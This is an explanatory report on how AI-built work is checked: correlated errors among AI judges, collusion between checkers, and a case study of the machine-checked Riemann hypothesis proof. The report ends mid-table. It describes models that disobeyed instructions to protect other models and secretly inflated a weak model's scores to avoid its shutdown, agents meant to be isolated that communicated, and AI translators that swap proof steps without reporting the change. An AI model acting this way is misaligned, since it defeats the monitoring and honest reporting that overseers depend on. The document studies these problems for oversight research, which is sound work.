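In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, the two agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13% or so.

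Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their developers and designs differed. An inspector who looks for disagreement between two models would miss these shared errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

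Nine models also judged other models' answers without a list of correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the analysis accounted for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had been right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

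Better models can still make better pairs of checkers, even if their mistakes are more correlated. Suppose a new generation of models misses 10% of faults instead of 20%, but the correlation doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Two checkers would then both miss 5.5% of faults, down from 8%, but the second would catch only 45% of what the first one missed, down from 60%. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the size of the trend today is uncertain.

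Larger panels of AI judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent. All nine agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

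Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula from survey statistics. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Some of the shared "errors" may be sentences that people themselves read in different ways, so the experiment probably overstates the problem for questions with one clear answer.

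*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar overlap among 21 judge set-ups that checked labels for products in online shops. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but this panel still did better than any single judge. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, lowering their error correlation from 0.53 to 0.34 would reduce the share of faults that both miss from about 12.5% to 9.4%.

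### Whether reading a model's internal state helps

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, reading their internal states could expose errors that comparing their answers would miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models from five families, all with weights that anyone can download. They gave pairs of models the same true and false statements and measured how often both accepted a false one. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from each model's activations whether a statement was true.

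When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements, a figure adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes too often. With probes, the share fell to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy. The m² part of the joint errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were therefore no more independent of one another than the answers' errors.

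Choosing models from different families helped even less. With one type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more from pair to pair, between 0.5% and 29%. Someone choosing a second checker should therefore measure how the particular pair performs and give more weight to accuracy than to the developer.

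Gorbett and colleagues also describe how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models about a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. On three of the datasets, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after the same allowance for saying yes too often. The test missed the rest because both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as agreeing on the right answer.

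A person with limited time can check the most suspicious agreements first. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the statements that both probes had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Between 31% and 48% of the top 10% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of statements picked at random. The detector did much worse on kinds of statement it had not seen in training. Ordinary probes trained only to separate true statements from false ones ranked the statements even better, so finding shared errors depends mainly on judging truth more accurately.

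### A fresh session or a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, studied a task closer to reviewing real programs and reports than classifying short statements is. The study included 900 review sessions on 30 pieces of work, made up of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, and each contained five planted errors. In some sessions, the same model reviewed the work in a fresh session, seeing only the finished piece. In others, different models reviewed it, the strongest of which was GPT-5.4.

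Two reviews by the same model found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64 errors, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces where all the sessions worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

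There were 65 errors that neither reviewer in the mixed pair caught. Their individual results imply that this number would have been about 54 if their misses were independent. The difference corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3, close to what the studies of multiple-choice answers and short statements found.

Song's exact figures deserve some caution. The three same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the first. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. A program counted the errors by matching reviewers' comments against descriptions in Korean. Most of the same-model reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors they found.

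Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model from another developer, did no better as a reviewer than the model that had written the work. The better choice of reviewer seemed to depend on the type of work. The same model in a fresh session scored best on code, while the other models scored better on tutorials. The score combines how many planted errors a reviewer found with how many false alarms it raised. Song did not test whether the difference between types of work was larger than chance would produce.

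### One model and two formal languages

Another way to separate errors is to have one model do the same task in two forms. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on specifications. If an AI system writes both a program and the formal specification the program has to meet, a mistake in the specification can let a faulty program pass.

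One of the tasks was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, one model wrote eight equivalent specifications that wrongly allowed −1 even when such a position existed. Only five attempts were correct, so choosing the most common version would have selected an incorrect specification.

Dai and colleagues instead broke the model's first attempts into parts and used those parts to build two small formal languages. Both languages can express everything in those attempts, but they divide it up so differently that the model can't reuse a formula's structure from one in the other. The model writes the specification separately in each language. The method accepts the two versions only if a solver, a program that analyzes logical formulas, confirms that they mean the same thing.

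When two specifications written in a single ordinary formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on an easier set of programming tasks and 10.1% of the time on a harder set. With the two constructed languages, these rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%, a drop of about an eighth on the easier set and almost half on the harder one.

The accepted specifications were also correct more often. On the harder tasks, 50% to 64% of them passed all the researchers' tests, depending on the model, compared with 26% to 58% of specifications chosen by voting. Forcing the two languages to differ in structure helped. When each language was instead built from a random half of the first attempts, the share of correct specifications was about 15% lower in relative terms.

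The method was reliable but left most tasks unresolved. It accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, while voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. But the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must often have chosen a wrong one. A human inspector is better off with a task marked as unresolved than with a wrong specification that looks settled. The method can still miss errors that all the first attempts share, because both languages consist of pieces from those attempts.

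### Agreeing to overlook a fault

In all these experiments, the checkers missed a fault because they didn't recognise it. A colluding checker recognises the fault but doesn't report it, which benefits the system it is supposed to check. Researchers can use planted faults to measure how often two checkers fail to recognise the same fault, but colluding checkers could report every planted fault and leave out the faults they are colluding to hide. An error correlation from a test would then be a poor guide to how the checkers behave in use.

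In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could get reliable work out of many powerful AI systems without trusting any one of them. The systems could deceive their users only if every system able to expose the deception went along with it. Each would have to identify which others would cooperate, and a mistake would risk exposure. Users can make this harder by choosing systems with different training and tasks, limiting their memory and communication, and rewarding those that report problems.

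Consulting more systems makes users more likely to discover a deception, because a single honest report that people can check is enough. If each of ten systems independently had a 90% chance of going along with a deception, all ten would do so only about 35% of the time. However, independence matters as much here as it does for honest mistakes. If similar training made all the systems willing to deceive users for the same reason, the tenth would add little protection beyond the first.

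Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of catastrophic risks from AI, replied that sufficiently advanced systems could cooperate without similar goals, as long as they had something to gain and could predict one another. In an example from his *AGI Ruin* (2022), one system designs a machine that secretly serves the designer's goals, and another system checks the design. The designer commits to sharing the gains with any checker that lets the design pass. If the checker understands the designer well enough to see that the commitment is real, both do better when the checker says nothing, even though they want different things. People could not join such a bargain because they can't reason reliably about how the systems work.

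The disagreement depends largely on how well AI systems can predict one another when their users are trying to prevent it. Yudkowsky's example requires a checker that can verify another system's commitments, which he thinks no mind of human ability could do. Drexler's precautions aim to keep the systems from getting the knowledge they would need to predict one another. Prediction should be easiest between copies of one model, so using different models could help prevent collusion even where it does little to make their honest mistakes more independent.

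Recent experiments suggest a simpler route to the same result. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes tests of eight models from six developers. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight still sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect the other model, in up to 99% of trials under some conditions. They did so even for models they had recognised as uncooperative.

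The result most relevant to inspection comes from Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), which reports that some models raised a poorly performing model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, a model changed the scores only when it believed people were not watching.

The models did this because they shared a tendency, without needing a bargain or clever prediction. Choosing a different developer would not have removed that tendency, which weakens Drexler's case for relying on diversity alone. However, in the tests, another model's fate depended on the grader's verdict, which need not be true of an ordinary code review. A sensible precaution is not to tell a checker whose work it is inspecting or what will follow from its report.

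The mathematical guarantee for questioning two provers in separate rooms disappears if the provers can talk. Anyone who wants to rely on something similar with AI systems therefore needs to test whether the systems are separate, as well as testing their answers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

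### Ways of dividing an inspection

How much shared mistakes and collusion matter depends on how people divide the work.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Effect of shared mistakes | Effect of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems inspect the same item | Fewer missed faults in that item | Extra checkers add little | Agreement means nothing |
| Each system inspects a different part | More of the work gets inspected | None on the average share of faults found | Little, since one dishonest checker can already hide faults in its part |
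| Systems earn rewards for confirmed faults | More reason to search and report | Faults that none can recognise stay hidden | Can defeat the rewards |

Having all the systems check the same item depends most on their making different mistakes, because the purpose is for one checker to catch what another misses. Mathematicians do this when they run a formal proof through several independently written proof checkers, which are programs that test each step against fixed rules.

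Giving each system a different part to review covers more of the work. Suppose a program has 100 modules, faults are equally likely in each, and the budget allows 100 reviews, each of which finds 80% of the faults in a module. One review per module finds 80% of all faults. Reviewing only 50 modules, twice each, finds 92% of the faults in those modules if the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, but only 46% of the total. When the volume of work is the main obstacle, it therefore makes sense to review every module once before reviewing any a second time. With 200 reviews, reviewing every module twice raises the total from 80% to 92%, or to 96% if the reviewers' errors are independent.

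The average in this example doesn't depend on whether the checkers differ, but the worst case does. Suppose the same kind of fault occurs in ten modules. Ten copies of one model might miss all ten faults, while ten different models would be more likely to find at least one, and people could then search for the others. Dividing the work by module also leaves the connections between modules unchecked. One module might output prices in cents while another reads them as euros, and each could look correct to a checker that sees only that module. Someone has to inspect the connections separately.

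Rewards for finding faults work with either arrangement, and debate is a two-sided version of them. For the rewards to work, at least one system must be able to recognise the fault and be disposed to report it, and a person or a test must be able to confirm the report. Rewarding every report would encourage false alarms, so the reward should depend on confirmation. The reward can also be larger for faults that no other system has reported. Each system would then earn the most by searching where the others don't, which could lower the correlation between their misses.

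No reward will help with a fault that none of the systems can recognise. Rewards also might not prevent collusion if the systems prioritise another goal. The models that protected other models acted against their assigned task.

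## Case study: machine-checked proofs that nobody has read

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude, the company's AI system, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and he published the proof on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. Thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true.

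Alpöge did not release a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code with practically no comments. The code is in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge also had a prose version but thought it unreadable. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then called that figure a joke. It was about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

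One inspector working at the careful rate for ordinary software, about 176,000 lines in a working year, would need almost a century to read the code, and might still not understand the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. The proof therefore exceeded both the volume limit and, for the time being, the difficulty limit. Yet the people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day.

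### How a proof checker reaches its verdict

A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians normally leave for readers to fill in, so a simple program can check it. In Lean, this program is called the kernel. Suppose a proof has established that every number divisible by 4 is even, and that 12 is divisible by 4. The author then concludes that 12 is even. The kernel checks this step against a fixed rule for applying a general fact to a particular case, and accepts it because the two facts fit together. If the author had instead cited the fact that 12 is divisible by 3, the facts wouldn't fit and the kernel would reject the proof. A long proof needs an enormous number of these checks, but none of them requires insight.

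Finding the steps of a proof takes insight. Lean includes programs that help with this, and an AI system can write its own, but the kernel doesn't rely on any of them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, stresses in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the part of Lean that builds proofs is untrusted by design and that the kernel has to reject bad steps on its own.

The kernel checks every step of the proof, so its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Interactive proofs offer similar soundness, but with an element of chance because they check only a random sample. Unlike in a debate, no person has to rule on a disputed step at the end. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one and whether the kernel works.

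### Four questions to ask about a Lean proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a guide for people who hear that a theorem must be correct because Lean has checked it. The guide, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
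3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Only the question about meaning needs a human reader. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, because an AI system could prove it and every checker would rightly accept the proof.

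Statements can also be long. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to its statement. These include the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which nobody he had met claimed to have checked carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong list of groups would probably make the theorem unprovable.

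### The lines people had to read

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Mathlib already contained a definition of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the main statement. The release contains four other theorems, one that restates the hypothesis and three that extend it to related functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that explains the statements clause by clause, counts 19 lines for all five theorems. The list of axioms, the basic assumptions that the proof may use, brings the total to 24.

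Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that every complex number at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, with exceptions for the negative even numbers and the number 1. The web page tests each exception by removing it. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at −2.

The exception for 1 is subtler. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version takes an arbitrary value there, about −0.977. If that value had been 0, a statement without the exception would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since it isn't 0, the exception makes no difference. Still, the mathematician David Loeffler, a specialist, overlooked the issue when he first announced a one-line formal statement, and two other specialists, Buzzard and Jordan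 Ellenberg, pointed it out.

The 24 lines also depend on definitions further down in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 51,692 declarations in the exported file of the bare statements, compared with 1,468,418 in the full proof. Volunteers reread the main definitions but relied on Mathlib's earlier review for most of the rest. Identical lines can differ in meaning if the definitions under them change. Anthropic staff later released a shorter proof whose statements matched the original letter for letter, but it used another version of Mathlib. Sutherland found differences in some lower-level definitions and had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

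Readers can reduce this dependence by reading a different statement that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to derive one such statement, Robin's inequality: for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n), where γ is about 0.577. The inequality involves no complex numbers and no zeta function, so readers can understand it without trusting Mathlib's zeta function. If Mathlib had defined the wrong function, the derivation would almost certainly have failed.

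### The questions a machine could settle

Compiling a large proof takes a lot of hardware. Buzzard tried to compile an earlier Anthropic project, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported a successful build within a day, and all of them got the same raw proof file.

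Code that compiles might still not prove the claimed theorem. A project could define its own "Riemann hypothesis" with a trivial meaning, or assume what it is supposed to prove. A tool called Comparator guards against both. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem without proof and a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator checks the submitted proof against these. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the file. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

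To rule out a kernel bug, volunteers ran several checkers on the proof. Most of the checkers worked from an export, a file of about 62 gigabytes containing the proof as plain data. Hidden code in Alpöge's files could not interfere with a checker that read only the export. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four of Buzzard's questions favourably.

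By 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately, but it was still checking the export, and Buzzard was waiting for the full Comparator run to finish. The shorter proof removed most of this delay. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the shorter proof passed a complete Comparator run with six checkers in five hours on 26 November.

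### When the checker itself is wrong

Running several checkers was a sensible precaution, because Lean's kernel had failed that summer. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. An AI system had helped to produce it, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

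According to de Moura's postmortem, the bug was in how the kernel checked certain nested data types. The kernel built a helper type and checked that instead, so it never checked parameters that the helper type didn't use. An author could put a nonsensical expression in one of those parameters and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

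The false proof had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, in a version that was a week out of date. Nanoda checked the spot that the kernel missed, but an unrelated bug made the old version accept the expression hidden in the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Separately maintained checkers can therefore have correlated errors, as separately trained language models can. OpenAI then helped to search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

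A different kind of bug turned up in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a bogus proof as checked. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs run on, and it affected every stable version up to and including 4.33.1, which was used to build Alpöge's proof. A successful build alone would therefore have been weak evidence that the proof was correct.

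The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends Comparator for them. So far this may reflect more caution than experience. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Still, inspectors gain nothing by waiting for the first such case before they use Comparator.

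### A checker that Claude wrote

Breitner responded to the bugs with a checker that comes with a proof that it is reliable. His first attempt justified each step in set theory as it ran, which was too slow for practical use. Its successor, con-leche, has one general proof that covers everything it accepts. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof shows that con-leche is consistent. Any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts can be read as a collection of true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be read that way, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This rules out both programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof" and flaws in Lean's underlying logic.

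A bug in the compiler or runtime could still make a correct program give wrong answers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same low-level bug is very unlikely to affect both programs.

| Checker | Origin | Result on Alpöge's proof |
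|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | Accepted every module |
| nanoda | Independent program in Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Close relative of the official kernel | Accepted every module, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Claude's program, with a consistency proof | Accepted the export in about three minutes |
| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted the export |

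Relying on Claude's checker, con-leche, for Claude's proof is less of a problem than relying on an AI reviewer's opinion, because con-leche's reliability rests on a theorem. As with any other theorem, people can read the statement and leave the proof to a checker. Lean's official kernel checked this theorem's proof, which makes the reasoning slightly circular, since a kernel bug could have let through a bad proof about con-leche. A false Riemann proof would then have had to exploit the resulting flaw in con-leche and also get past nanoda, which is not part of this circular reasoning.

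Machine checking still requires some trust. The consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as de Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), though most of mathematics already depends on that assumption. Someone has to read the consistency theorem and decide whether it means what it should. People also rely on compilers, processors and the program that exports the proof. Most people also have to trust whoever ran the checks, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran theirs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. However, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude. Sutherland published the exported proof with digital fingerprints of the files, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it.

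### Results without a matching certificate

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, around 45% of them with Lean code. By mid-November, three papers without Lean code had been withdrawn over a sign error. This is only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are safer. Three errors distributed at random would all fall in papers without code about one time in six, and a single shared error would do so more than half the time.

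A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code doesn't even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard expected the remaining files to pass his tests, but for many of them nobody had yet gone through all four questions.

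Even when the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, the two proofs may differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two don't correspond. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a different one that works and not report the change. The theorem is then true, but the Lean proof doesn't show that the paper's methods are safe to reuse. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That is a worst-case result and doesn't rule out good translations of ordinary papers.

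The Fermat proof has a milder form of this gap. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare the proof with the papers it draws on. The final statement is right, but some intermediate results are narrower than the published ones or use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in either the Lean proof or the papers.

People overstate what a checker has shown even when the code is their own. *The Footprint Moved* reports what happened when Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. All the remaining errors about the mathematics were in material that no checker examines.

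Without a formal proof, people have to read the argument itself, which is slow and uncertain if the argument is long. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, according to Torres's summary. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with AI models.

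### From theorems to software

The same method works for programs, since "this program never does X" can be a theorem. Con-leche's consistency proof, for example, is a theorem about what a program will accept. AI systems may make such proofs much quicker to write. Breitner began his first attempt with Claude on 30 July, and Lean included con-leche by mid-October, while a separate project to verify lean4lean has run for several years.

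A proof about a program can cover less than people assume. Suppose a company has a proof that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size when it runs as a single thread. Attackers often break in through memory errors, in which a program uses memory that it shouldn't, so the proof would be valuable, and it would cover far more inputs than anyone could test. But it would not cover longer inputs or several threads running at once, and it would not establish whether the library computes the right answers. The function that ignored refunds in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could have been proved memory-safe.

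To catch that fault, somebody has to write a specification that requires refunds to reduce the balance. Once a program is proved to meet its specification, any remaining fault is one that the specification allows, leaving aside faults in the checker and the hardware. People therefore need to inspect the specification, which is often much shorter than the program but can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

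Specifying software correctly is harder than specifying the Riemann hypothesis was. Mathematicians have studied the hypothesis for more than 150 years and agree on what it means, and its formal version existed before the proof. The requirements for a new billing system may exist only in a few people's heads, and the AI system that writes the program may also write the specification. When Kaufman and colleagues showed programmers single AI-written assertions, which are small pieces of specification, the programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect ones. Reviewers who inspect 500 lines of specification instead of 100,000 lines of code have much less to read, but they may still miss many of the errors.

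The techniques that people used on the Riemann statement could help here. An inspector can remove a clause from the specification and see which bad programs then satisfy it, or look for a useless program that satisfies the full specification, such as the one that returns an empty list. An AI assistant can search for these programs, since the inspector can check each one it finds. The inspector can also ask for proofs of simple consequences of the specification, just as Robin's inequality follows from the Riemann hypothesis. In the billing system, one consequence should be that a charge and an equal refund leave the balance unchanged. These techniques don't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

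### Whether a certified proof is enough

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that proofs should be intelligible and shareable. On their account, mathematicians value a proof because anyone can, in principle, go through it alone and so have a reason to believe the result that doesn't rest on somebody's word. A proof that no person can follow doesn't give that reason.

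This argument is more convincing about insight than about trust. Very few people could check a 940-page proof in advanced number theory themselves, so nearly everyone relies on a handful of experts, whereas anyone with access to a large computer can rerun the check of the Riemann proof. They would have to trust the software, but many people have tried to find flaws in it, and it exists in several independent versions. However, the check doesn't show them why the theorem is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that nobody knew at the time: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

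People who accept certification put reliability first. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres and later led the work to formalise it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that he values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy in the Riemann proof was "approximately zero". Williams (2026) argues in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had failed. That is a fair account of the proof, but the statement it proves needs to be inspected separately.

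The two sides mostly want different things from a proof, and an inspector of AI-built work may want either. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds, perhaps because another result depends on it, needs only the certificate and the statement. So does a company that needs to know whether a library can crash on inputs of a certain size. For these purposes, the difficulty of the proof no longer matters, as long as people can understand the statement.

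People need to understand a proof when they want to change it or use its ideas elsewhere. A certificate covers one exact version, and even a change in the surrounding software can stop the proof from compiling. Two of the 26 files that Artificial Wasteland tested no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. A maintainer who doesn't understand the proof has to go back to an AI system for each repair. The certificate also doesn't show a mathematician which other problems the new ideas might solve.

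Mathematicians have started working towards that understanding. Terence Tao has argued that the field should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on what he calls digestion, the work of explaining results and finding the right proofs for them. Rubinstein, with help from several AI systems, has drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof. So far, the guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk that Plus Maths covered in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

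The proof has also become much shorter. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that volunteers first tried deleting unused code, but could remove only about 8% of the proof. They also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the whole, while the rest builds the mathematical tools it needs. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition with explanations for people has about 300,000. At 800 lines a day, one person could read the compact edition in 95 working days instead of almost a century. Dense mathematics surely takes longer to read than ordinary code, but within a week the proof's length has largely stopped being an obstacle, and the remaining one is the difficulty of the mathematics.

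People may need some of that understanding just to keep inspecting statements. Buzzard and Ellenberg saw what was wrong with the first formal version of the hypothesis because they knew how the zeta function behaves near 1. Checking the definitions of the sporadic groups requires similar knowledge. Future theorems will involve concepts that AI systems have introduced, and if nobody has worked through the proofs that use those concepts, it will be hard to find anyone who can tell whether a 20-line statement about them is the right one.

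## How AI-written software and research are reviewed in practice

Dozens of volunteers and several proof checkers examined the Riemann proof within days. Ordinary AI-written software rarely comes with a formal statement that a checker could test, so most companies still rely on a colleague to review each change before it goes into the product. These reviewers now have far more code to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

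### Review records from open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues measured how human review has changed in the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI. In each quarter of the study, these projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests, which are packages of edits that a programmer submits for others to review. The study compares the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

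The researchers identified AI-assisted changes by the traces that coding tools often leave, such as the line "Generated with Claude Code". They found traces in 17% of the changes submitted from April to June 2026. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no traces. The researchers also separated out 42 bulk accounts, each with 300 or more accepted changes in a single quarter. The last two rows of the table come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

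| | Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | No AI use detected, June 2026 | AI use detected, June 2026 | Bulk accounts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
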